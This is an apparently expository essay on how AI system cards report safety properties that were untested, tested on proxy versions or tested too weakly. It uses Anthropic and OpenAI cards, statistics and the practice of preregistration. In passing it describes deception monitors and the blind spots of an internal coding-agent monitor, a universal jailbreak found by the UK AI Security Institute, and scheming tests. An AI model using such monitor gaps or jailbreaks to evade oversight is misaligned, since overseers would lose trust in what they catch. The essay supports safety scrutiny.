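# How AI system cards report safety properties that were untested or poorly tested

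## What system cards report and who relies on them

A system card is a public document in which an AI developer reports what a model can do, which safety tests it went through and why the developer decided to release it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish system cards for new models. The cards have grown long, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model released that February, has more than 200 pages.

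Much of a card concerns safety properties, which are claims about a model that bear on harm, such as "it refuses to help with weapons" or "it does not sabotage code". Developers support these claims mostly with evaluations, which are tests with a defined procedure. But some properties are not tested, and some tests are very unlikely to detect a problem even if there is one. Most readers have no other account of the testing, so they depend on the card to tell them about these gaps.

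### From model cards to system cards

The system card descends from the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one- or two-page record. They worried that people learned of a model's errors only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, for example, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Documentation for such models, if it existed, gave very little information about performance. A model card would therefore list the intended uses, the uses out of scope, the test data and the results, with separate figures for groups such as women, older people or people with darker skin. Mitchell and colleagues wrote example cards for a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. Developers would not have to reveal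 proprietary training techniques.

Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) proposed a new kind of document because most models inside products are not self-contained in the way a smile detector is. The same image classifier might be used in a tool that flags harmful posts or in one that recommends posts, so describing the classifier alone leaves out much of what happens to the user. Meta's pilot card described how Instagram ranks its feed. OpenAI adopted the name for its language models and its image generators, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to an earlier card for DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) credited both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and treated use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system.

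The meaning of a result can depend on whether it describes the model alone or the whole system, including its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model under two names. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal rate measured on Fable partly reflects those safeguards, so a reader cannot assume it applies to Mythos.

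Developers do not follow a common template. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards, Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" and Google relies mainly on model cards. The term "safety report" covers all of these.

It also covers risk reports. A system card accompanies a launch and presents test results, while in a risk report the developer argues for a conclusion about a particular danger. Anthropic wrote one on the danger that Opus 4.6's own actions might contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged that risk to be "very low but not negligible". Anthropic explained on its policy page that it had promised such reports because judging whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability had come to require more subjective assessments than it liked.

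Anthropic's later risk reports cover several models at once, some of them unreleased. They are organised by threat, and each threat's section covers the relevant models, the mitigations and an overall assessment of risk. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), a new report appears every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition has 186 pages. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains its public commitments on catastrophic risk, sets these reports their own rules on timing, redactions and external review. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI valued the added transparency but pointed out that the reports still rest largely on what the company chooses to disclose about itself.

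### From training run to published card

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card describes the whole process leading to release. A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, then uses feedback from people and other models to train it to be helpful and to decline harmful requests, saving copies called snapshots along the way. Anthropic tested several snapshots that had gone through broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots, and the final release candidate.

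A helpful-only model is a version without the safeguards and harmlessness training. Testers want one because refusals hide ability. An ordinary model asked for a step in making a pathogen will probably decline, and the resulting low score doesn't show whether it knew the answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise recommends in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that testers confirm that a low score reflects limited capability and not another cause, such as refusal.

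Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing effort or further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Elicitation can greatly affect scores. On one of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools and work in steps) as with the standard one. If Anthropic had tried only the standard scaffold, the card would have accurately reported a score that was less than half of what the model could achieve.

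Some snapshots did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests, others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic used the highest score that any snapshot achieved on each test. For example, if one snapshot scored 40% on biology and 70% on hacking, and another scored 55% and 60%, the assessment would use 55% and 70%, even though neither snapshot achieved both. This errs on the side of caution for dangerous capabilities. It would make less sense for behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive, because readers want to know about the version that people will actually use. Anthropic generally reported results from the final model unless it specified otherwise, so readers have to check which snapshot each figure came from.

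The developer then compares the model with capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous capability, set in advance in the developer's policy, at which it has promised stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, AI R&D-4, is the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Another, CBRN-4, concerns weapons. A developer's conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold is called a rule-out.

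Anthropic ruled out both for Opus 4.6, with some difficulty. The model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the limit Anthropic had set for straightforwardly ruling out AI R&D-4, so the company relied on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None believed the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools, although some thought powerful enough scaffolding would already bring it close.

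A developer can shorten a safety assessment by showing that the new model is no more capable than one already judged acceptable, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins this way, with the finding that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as very low. This approach saves a lot of work, but any weakness in the older assessment carries over to the new one.

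The results then went through internal review. For Opus 4.6, three specialist teams summarised their findings in a Capabilities Report, and a separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised it. Both documents went to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive, who decided to release the model under "AI Safety Level 3", a defined set of deployment and security safeguards. OpenAI has a similar process under its *Preparedness Framework*, which has thresholds named High and Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. At both companies, executives of the firm that wants to sell the model decide whether to release it. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI also called its evaluations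 "one part" of its decision-making on safety and deployment, so even complete test results would not give all the grounds for a release.

Developers sometimes correct their cards after publication. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the stated token budget for one result from one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to unlimited. The edit is small, but anyone comparing that result with another model's would need to know about it.

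### The readers, and what they can check

Mitchell and colleagues expected the readers of model cards to include policymakers, organisations choosing software, other developers and the people affected by a model. System cards have much the same readers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes regulators who cannot reliably assess safety without consistent reporting, and hospitals, schools and public agencies with little information about a model's risks. Regulators now have a more formal interest because some laws require developers to publish; OpenAI issued a framework in May 2026 that relates its safety practices to California's and the European Union's requirements. Sidhpurwala and colleagues explain that business customers can use a card's list of limitations to decide where to add their own guardrails or have a person check the output.

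Outside researchers treat the cards as data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a scoring sheet on the transparency of GPT-4, gave OpenAI a point for disclosing how it curates data, based on a section of the system card. Commentators use the cards to judge releases. After reading the model's card, Zvi Mowshowitz, publishing as thezvi, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that he thought Anthropic had been right to release the model, but also that the company's process "is breaking down".

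Few of these readers could repeat the tests. Anthropic ran every evaluation of Opus 4.6 in-house except where it named an outside tester, and only the final snapshot of the model is publicly available. Several tests exist only inside the company, and nobody else can survey its staff. OpenAI set an early precedent for withholding background that an independent investigator would want. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety.

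Independent groups ran some of the benchmarks in the Opus 4.6 card, such as the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, but these measure general ability and provide little evidence about harm. The UK AI Security Institute and the testing firm Apollo Research examined the model's alignment before release. Such outside testers usually depend on the developer for access, and their findings may reach the public through the developer's own card. In its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said it includes such findings "where possible and relevant".

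### Three states of evidence

For any safety property, a reader who cannot rerun the tests wants to know whether the developer tested it and got an informative result, tested it and got an uninformative result, or did not test it.

A result is informative if it would probably have come out differently had the model lacked the property. In a trial reported in the Opus 4.6 card, people did a biology task with the model's help, and their protocols still contained critical errors that made them unworkable. A more dangerous model could have produced workable protocols, so the result is somewhat informative, though Anthropic said it remained substantially uncertain about the CBRN-4 rule-out.

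A test result is uninformative if it would have been likely whether or not the model had the safety property being tested. A common cause is saturation, where models score so high on a test that it no longer tells them apart. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that its recent models were close to perfect on its standard test of refusing disallowed requests, and that the test no longer usefully measured incremental changes. On capability tests, saturation hides how far a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. Opus 4.6, for example, solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, when allowed 30 attempts at each.

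OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that image capabilities and custom fine-tuning (further training by customers) were out of scope, so readers at least know that these were not tested.

Probability theory makes the difference exact. Let $H$ be the claim that the property holds and $R$ the test result. Bayes' rule says:

$$\frac{P(H\mid R)}{P(\text{not }H\mid R)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(R\mid H)}{P(R\mid \text{not }H)}$$

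The last fraction is the weight of the evidence. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a model is safe in some respect. If safe models pass a test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%, a pass multiplies the odds by nine and the reader should be 90% confident. If safe models pass 99% of the time and unsafe ones 95%, a pass multiplies the odds by about 1.04, which moves the reader from 50% to 51%. With no test there is nothing to multiply by, and the reader stays at 50%. (A *failure* on the easy test would still be telling, since unsafe models fail it five times as often. It is the pass that is nearly worthless.)

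A reader learns almost as little from an uninformative pass as from a missing test. Filling in a missing test may only require running an existing evaluation, but replacing a saturated test requires developing a harder one, which can take much longer.

A favourable summary leaves all of this out. "We have no evidence that the model does X" is true whether a thorough test found nothing, a weak test found nothing, or nobody looked. The Opus 4.6 card has a milder version of this problem. In the abstract, on page 3, Anthropic called the model well-aligned and said that none of the problems it had found affected its deployment assessment. Readers learn on page 13 that benchmarks could no longer settle the AI R&D-4 question, and on page 15 that the model had saturated the cyber tests.

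Anthropic could fairly answer that both admissions appear near the front and that an abstract has to leave things out. But many people know these documents only through a summary, either the abstract or a journalist's account, and not every summary includes the caveat. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) did report the company's statement that its most concrete tests no longer capture gains in capability.

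The states can also get mixed up before anyone writes a summary. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a survey question as a "no".

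## Safety properties that were not tested

A safety property is untested if nobody ran an evaluation for it on the model and configuration that the developer released. The configuration matters because the same model can do more with extra computing time or better tools, and will refuse more with extra filters. A card may therefore include a score for a property that is untested by this definition, because the score came from an earlier snapshot or a weaker configuration.

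Developers seldom call a property untested. Readers find a missing row in a table, or a phrase like "not included in this report", and have to guess the reason. The developer may have run the test but withheld the result, or run it only on another version. It may have considered the property irrelevant, had no method for testing it, planned to test it after release, or overlooked it. Some of these reasons should worry readers much more than others.

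### What a gap can mean

In the December 2024 system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the US and UK AI safety institutes had evaluated a version of the model before release, but left out their results. Readers can't tell whether the results were favorable, but they know which organizations to ask.

It is worse if a developer runs a test and never mentions it. Suppose readers care about 100 properties, and 20% have problems, whether or not they are tested. The developer tests 50 and publishes all 40 good results but only 5 of the 10 bad ones. The card then omits 55 properties, of which 15 have problems (10 that were never tested and 5 whose results were withheld). A reader who finds a property missing should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a problem from 20% to 27%. If the developer had marked the 50 untested properties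 as "not run", the reader could have kept the estimate for those at 20%. An honest developer therefore gains by saying which tests it skipped, because otherwise readers have to suspect all of its omissions equally.

Some properties go untested because they don't apply to the model. OpenAI did not run its image-refusal test on o1-preview and o1-mini, two relatives of o1, because neither accepts images, and that gap is no cause for concern. A gap matters more when a developer gives a property less priority because it judges another more important. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company prioritises biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe, and that it uses the biological results as indicators for both. Readers therefore learn very little about chemical risks. The gap does less harm than it might because OpenAI applied its High-level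 safeguards to both domains anyway, and a bad chemical result would have required the same safeguards, at least below the Critical level.

Other properties have no good test yet. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described emotional dependency as particularly hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. Such a statement is not evidence either way about the property, and it will probably go out of date. By April 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.5 for emotional reliance in long conversations with a simulated, adversarial user.

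A developer may also leave a test until after the launch. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, examined two pre-release snapshots of GPT-5.5 and finished two weeks before the release. The snapshots differed slightly from the released model, so SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on that model and report any differences as needed. The repeat tests would come too late to inform the decision to release, but outsiders can later check whether SecureBio carried out the plan, because the tester and the tests are specified.

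If the developer gives no reason for a gap, readers can rarely find the answer elsewhere. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. The results cover benchmarks in general, not only safety tests, but they suggest that when a developer skips a test, usually nobody else will have published a score.

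### Results from another version

A proxy result comes from another model version or configuration and is offered as evidence about the released one. Developers use proxies because they often keep training a model until shortly before launch, which leaves little time for experts to test the final version.

The o1 card shows what can go wrong when a developer doesn't identify which results come from a model tested in place of the released one. OpenAI wrote on 5 December 2024 that the evaluations pertained to "the full family of o1 models" and that exact numbers for the production model might vary slightly. Readers noticed that o1 did worse than the older o1-preview on several tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon then explained online that some of the tests had used an earlier snapshot, which followed instructions less well than the released model. thezvi concluded in *The o1 System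 Card Is Not About o1* that the card largely described a model other than the one OpenAI had released. He had asked the company which results came from which version and had received no substantive answer after two days.

On 19 December OpenAI (2024) added a section called "Scope of testing" to the card. The company had run its standard safety tests on the released version, including those for refusals and for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). It had used a "near-final" snapshot for the dangerous-capability tests and for external red teaming, in which outside experts try to provoke bad behaviour. This meant that thezvi had been wrong to attribute o1's weak result on one jailbreak test to the older snapshot, a mistake that a short note on the first day would have prevented.

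He was right about the part that mattered more for ruling out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI defended the proxy by arguing that both versions had the same base model and differed only in incremental training, which had improved format and instruction following, so it determined that the earlier results still applied. But better instruction following can matter a lot in a test where the model has to operate tools. METR, which tested o1 as an agent, estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, and thezvi pointed out that these included failures to use the tools correctly. A snapshot that follows instructions better will probably fail less often in this way, and higher scores could overturn a finding that the model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI may well have been right that the difference was small, but the new section included no repeated test to show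 it.

Even with the added section, readers can't tell which model one result describes. OpenAI used a second model to search the chain of thought, the reasoning text that o1 writes before it answers, for signs of deception, and reported that this monitor flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses". In describing its method, OpenAI said the responses came from o1-preview, but in the added section it listed chain-of-thought safety among the tests it had run on the released version. It may have run the monitor on both models, or used "o1" loosely for the whole family.

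The corrected card was also out of date when it appeared. OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on 17 December, which the card excluded in a footnote. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* was clearer about which snapshot produced which results. It named both snapshots and used proxy results only for red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants, while all other results came from the final model.

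Safeguards can change after a test too. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. This single method drew harmful answers to every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem. The final configuration did block every serious cyber jailbreak that external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed, which is evidence that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses those campaigns found. How long a new team of experts would need to find another jailbreak is untested, and OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing enough for readers to see this.

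### Extra computation and the Pro versions

OpenAI sells some of its models in a Pro version, which is the same underlying model with "parallel test time compute". As far as outsiders can tell, this means the system works through a question several times at once and selects the best attempt. OpenAI considered the safety results for the ordinary GPT-5 reasoning model "strong proxies" for the Pro version, so it did not rerun most of the tests. It reran the biology tests because the model was near the High threshold in that area and extra computation could raise its scores.

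*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, argued that OpenAI should instead have used only the Pro version for any dangerous-capability test not run under time pressure. These tests are meant to measure the most a user could do with the product, and a user with a dangerous project can pay for Pro. OpenAI's likely answer, as reconstructed by outsiders, is that the ordinary model should already be safe under any scaffolding customers might build, and Pro is one more scaffold. That answer works only if the tests on the ordinary model included scaffolding about as strong as Pro's.

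The argument resumed in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day. OpenAI introduced its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) as covering the Thinking model. Two outside researchers then published a post claiming that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several risky kinds of work, and that OpenAI had released it without any safety evaluations. They had found the issue by accident while testing another model. They spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, noticed a large gain, and found no published safety results to compare it with.

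Readers of the post soon replied that Pro was probably not a separate model, and that OpenAI had been using the ordinary version as a proxy since at least o3-pro in 2025. The two researchers corrected their post to say that Pro was probably scaffolding around the Thinking model. They also withdrew their claim that nobody had raised the problem before, and said they should have looked harder. They still recommended that outside groups test such systems quickly after release, and cited GPT-5's biology tests, where OpenAI had made an exception to using the proxy. Outsiders had no way of knowing whether extra computation was also worth measuring for GPT-5.4.

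I think the corrected version of their complaint is better. The evidence supports a complaint that OpenAI used a proxy without saying so, because readers had to piece together from older documents why the results for Thinking were supposed to cover Pro. The claim of "a new model with no safety testing" is unsupported, since OpenAI had tested the underlying model and may have tested Pro privately.

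Seven weeks later, OpenAI addressed the Pro version in the GPT-5.5 card. It again called the ordinary results strong proxies for Pro's, but added the qualifier "generally", and it tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards. On a set of biochemistry problems, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The gain from GPT-5.5 to Pro was therefore about five times the gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. On a test of the practical, unwritten knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% once OpenAI excluded refusals, and Pro scored just above it at 81.67%.

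### When a proxy is sound

Extra computation doesn't help equally on every task. Suppose that a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that the system always recognises a correct answer. With $k$ attempts, it succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a task 5% of the time, a system that gives it 16 attempts solves the task 56% of the time. A task that the model already solves 95% of the time can gain only five percentage points, and a task that it can never solve gains nothing. So the largest gains come on tasks that the model solves occasionally and whose answers are easy to check, such as whether a piece of attack code works. Real gains are usually smaller than the formula gives, because attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way and the system may not recognise a correct answer.

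The formula also applies to refusals. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, there is a 15% chance that at least one of 16 attempts complies. A system that selects the most detailed answer might then show the user the compliant one, whereas a system that selects the most common answer would almost always refuse. Safety in the Pro setting therefore has to be measured directly, because the same weights could be safer or less safe there, depending on a selection method that OpenAI has not described in its cards.

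For a dangerous capability, let $s_T$ be the score of the tested version, $s_R$ the score that the released version would get, and $L$ the level at which the developer's conclusion would change. The proxy supports the conclusion if there is a known bound $\delta$ on the gain such that

$$s_R \le s_T+\delta < L.$$

Having the same weights doesn't tell us the value of $\delta$, but it makes measuring the gain on a few tests and expecting a similar gain on related ones more reasonable. That expectation is weaker if the developer has trained the model further, as with o1. To measure the gain, the developer repeats a small number of tests on the released version. These spot checks are most useful where the formula predicts a large gain.

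Testing only the ordinary GPT-5.5 model would have led to the right conclusion about the Pro setting in biochemistry, but not in practical biological knowledge. OpenAI had decided beforehand that a gain of 30 points in biochemistry over GPT-5.4 would need further investigation. GPT-5.5 improved by 1.35 points and the Pro setting added 6.94, for a total of 8.29, so both were well below the threshold. In practical biological knowledge, the ordinary model scored below the expert baseline and Pro scored above it. The margin is small enough that chance could account for it, and crossing the baseline changed nothing because OpenAI already treated the model as High in biology. But a developer that tested only the ordinary model and relied on that baseline to rule out a dangerous capability would have reached the wrong conclusion about Pro.

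Cybersecurity is harder to settle. OpenAI sensibly didn't run its hacking competition tasks on Pro, because the ordinary model had already saturated them. It tested the ordinary model with large amounts of compute to rule out the Critical level, which partly covers Pro. However, the UK AI Security Institute allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt at its narrower cyber tasks and 100 million for its simulated networks, and performance was still rising at those limits, so nobody has yet found the point at which $\delta$ stops growing.

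A proxy can also err on the safe side, as in the dangerous-capability tests for which Anthropic reported the highest-scoring snapshot of Opus 4.6.

### How to report a gap

The Opus 4.6 card also gives a good example of how to report a missing result, though a very minor one. τ²-bench tests how well a model handles simulated customers while following a company's policies, and it has three parts. Anthropic said it was reporting two of them, retail and telecom. It described the third, which covers airline reservations and rebookings, and explained that it had left out those results because the benchmark still lacked fixes for policy loopholes that Anthropic had described in its Opus 4.5 card.

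Readers therefore know what is missing, what it would have measured, why it is missing and what would have to change for it to be included again. They can also look up the loopholes. I would add only whether Anthropic ran the airline part, because "We do not include the Airline results" could mean that it has a score and distrusts it, or that it never ran the test.

OpenAI was almost as specific about CVE-Bench, a set of 40 tasks in which a model attacks vulnerable web applications. It ran 34 of them on GPT-5.5, citing infrastructure problems, but didn't say which six it left out. A model that scored 90% on those 34 tasks could score anywhere from 76.5% to 91.5% on all 40. If OpenAI had named the six, outside researchers could at least judge whether they were unusually hard.

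### Is the list of untested properties endless?

A developer might object that it can't list everything it didn't test. A card that tried to would be useless, and readers would probably miss the few important gaps among thousands of trivial ones, such as whether the model's medical advice varies by day of the week.

A system card can't list every safety property that wasn't tested, because that list would be endless. Readers only need to know about the gaps in a few existing lists: the dangers named in the developer's own policy, the tests it ran on the previous model, the uses it can foresee, and whatever the law requires it to assess. Each of these lists is finite or can be made finite. For each item, the developer would say whether it tested the property on the released version, relied on a proxy, or didn't test it, and give the reason in one sentence.

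The easiest way to start a list of untested safety properties is with the developer's own policy. OpenAI's policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so the list should include the lack of separate chemical tests for GPT-5.5. OpenAI did explain this omission. Developers write these policies themselves and could remove dangers to avoid reporting gaps, but the policies are public, so readers could at least spot a removal easily.

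OpenAI already explains why it dropped or stopped reporting some of the previous model's tests. In the GPT-5.5 card, it said it had dropped two image tests because other tests covered the same harms, and had stopped reporting high-school and college-level hacking tasks because models had become too capable for them. It had also discontinued two tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, one about scheming and one about memory, because of grading problems. Readers might disagree with some of these decisions, but they can find them without comparing two long documents.

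This is unfair to a developer that tested a great deal last year, because it has many omissions to explain while one that tested almost nothing has none. But the explanation takes only a sentence per test, and the other lists still apply to the developer that tested almost nothing.

Foreseeable uses are the hardest to identify, but product features are a reasonable guide because each new feature creates new ways for things to go wrong. Unlike o1-preview, o1 let outside developers attach their own message to every prompt from their users. OpenAI recognised that someone could use these messages to get around the model's safeguards, so it tested whether o1 follows the right instructions when they conflict. If OpenAI had added the feature without these tests, the gap would have been easy to identify. The same method can identify other relevant tests, such as whether a model that browses the web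 follows instructions hidden in pages, or whether a model that edits files deletes them by accident.

These reference lists solve the more ordinary problem of a developer not disclosing that it never tested for a danger it knew about, but they can't include a danger that nobody has imagined. OpenAI got some evidence of how serious this limitation is by testing the monitor that checks its internal coding agents for misbehaviour. It removed each known category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions in turn and checked whether the monitor still detected examples of it. The monitor rated 95% of the serious cases at severity 2 or above, on a scale that runs to 4, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so many serious cases of an unfamiliar kind would probably have gone unread. OpenAI is building further review stages to catch them.

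### Selective reporting and plans fixed in advance

Reference lists help readers find tests that a developer didn't run, but not tests that it ran and then omitted after seeing the results. Omitting them is selective reporting, which can make a published result misleading even if every number in it is accurate.

Suppose an unsafe model passes a certain kind of jailbreak test 30% of the time and a safe model passes it 90% of the time. If the developer chose one test in advance and the model passed, the odds that the model is safe triple. If the developer instead ran five independent tests of this kind and published only one that the model passed, the system card would look identical, but the result would be much weaker evidence. An unsafe model passes at least one of five tests with probability $1-0.7^5$, or about 83%, and a safe model almost always does, so the published pass raises the odds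 by a factor of only 1.2.

Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer. Researchers running a clinical trial are expected to register beforehand which outcomes they will measure and which is primary. Otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report only the two that improved. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested how well registration works. For all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, they compared the outcomes in each article with those the researchers had specified in advance.

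On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them. In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), the discrepancies were serious enough for the team to send the journal a letter of correction. The journals published 23 of these letters.

Registration allowed outsiders to catch researchers who switched outcomes, but it did not stop the switching, even in journals with careful editors. Without the earlier records, the 58 faulty articles would have looked just like the nine good ones. Catching the switches also took a team willing to go through the trials by hand, and a registry would achieve very little if nobody compared it with the final reports.

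An AI developer could do something similar by listing its planned tests before it sees any results. The list would name each test and its version, the model snapshot and settings, and the score that would change the developer's conclusion. OpenAI already sets some of these scores in advance, such as the 30-point limit in biochemistry. But it published that limit in the same document as the result, so readers have to take the company's word that the limit came first. Publishing the list earlier, or filing it with an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute, would remove that doubt.

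Developers can fairly object to registering tests in advance, because they often discover halfway through that a test is broken or that a new model needs a test nobody had planned. Their work also moves much faster than a clinical trial. OpenAI, for example, discontinued a scheming test because of a mismatch between monitor and grader, which is a good reason to stop using it. Registration allows such changes if the developer records them and their dates. Goldacre and colleagues objected to changes only when researchers had not declared them.

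I worry more about enforcement. Clinical trials take months or years and need patients, so they are hard to run secretly before registration. But a developer can run most automated tests on an early snapshot of a model in an afternoon, see roughly how the model will do, and then register the tests it expects the model to pass. An outside body could reduce this problem by also asking for logs of earlier runs, but it would depend on the developer to hand over all of them.

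There is also little infrastructure for preregistration yet. Reuel and colleagues included it in their framework for what evaluators should report, but left it out of the fields that their public database collects. They reasoned that evaluators won't fill in fields about decisions that leave no published trace, and that separate registration systems should hold such records. That is probably realistic, but without those fields, readers can't use the database to find tests whose results developers never published, because it draws on published results.

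## Tests too weak to support the conclusion drawn from them

Even if a developer registers a test in advance, runs it on the released version and publishes the full result, readers may learn very little from it. They can work out how inadequate such a test is from three probabilities: that the model is dangerous, as estimated before testing; that a safe model would pass; and that a dangerous model would pass.

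Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. The model then passes a biology test by scoring below the level that would cause concern. Safe models pass this test 95% of the time, but dangerous ones also pass 60% of the time, because testers often fail to bring out what a model can do. Among 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 120 of those pass, while 760 of the 800 safe ones pass. So 120 of the 880 models that pass are dangerous, or about 14%. If only 5% of dangerous models passed, 10 of the 770 passing models would be dangerous, or about 1%.

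In both cases the developer could truthfully write that the model scored below its threshold.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on the decision. Let $d_0$ be the chance of danger before the test, $d^*$ the highest chance at which the developer would release the model without extra safeguards, and $r$ the pass rate of safe models divided by the pass rate of dangerous ones. A pass supports the release only if

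$$r \;\ge\; \frac{d_0}{1-d_0}\times\frac{1-d^*}{d^*}.$$

A developer that starts at 20% and wants to get below 5% needs a ratio of at least 4.75. The weaker test has a ratio of about 1.6, and the better one has a ratio of 19. But a developer that starts at 50%, perhaps because the new model is much more capable in general, needs a ratio of 19 to reach 5%. So a test that was good enough for last year's model can be inadequate for this year's.

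Several weak tests could together support a stronger conclusion if they were independent, but the tests in a system card seldom are. Four independent tests with a ratio of 1.6 would lower the chance of danger from 20% to about 4%. But if the same team runs all four with the same scaffold, and that scaffold hid the model's ability in the first test, it will probably hide it in the others too.

The pass rate of dangerous models is the hardest of the three numbers to find, because developers rarely have a dangerous model to test. They can roughly estimate it by running the test on a model known to have the ability. Without that result, readers have to judge the pass rate from how the developer ran the test.

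### Too few trials

Many safety tests look for a bad behaviour and don't find it. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A model with no failures in 300 trials could still fail about 1% of the time. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which says that when no trials fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials. A 1% failure rate may be fine for a model that a few researchers use, but if customers give the model a million tasks a day, it means 10,000 failures a day. To show a rate below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials with no failures.

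The rule assumes that the trials are independent. A developer might reach 300 trials by running 30 prompts ten times each. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the prompt, that is closer to 30 independent trials than to 300, and the bound is about 10%. The rule also assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will send.

Capability tests have the same problem with repeated tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks in which a model works at a computer's command line. Anthropic ran each task 15 times for Opus 4.6, or 1,335 trials in total, and the average score was 65.4%. Repetition removes most of the luck in individual runs, but it doesn't add new tasks. If the model solved each task either every time or never, the choice of tasks alone would give the score a standard error of about five percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 1,335 separate tasks.

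METR's time horizon estimates can be very uncertain. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon at a 50% success rate as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of over 20 hours that METR thought was probably noise from limited test data. This result can't rule out a ten-hour horizon, which is more than twice the estimate.

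Rare failures are easy to miss in a test with few trials, so a short test for something like sabotage will usually make a model look safer than it is, even though having few trials doesn't bias the average score. Readers can correct for this only if they know the number of trials and the spread of results, which researchers often leave out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

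### Weak elicitation and safeguards left on

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer on a dangerous-capability test. In an extreme case, Anthropic's experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's score on one research task, but ordinary settings matter too. In Anthropic's runs of Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with a general-purpose scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at its lowest effort setting and 65.4% at its highest.

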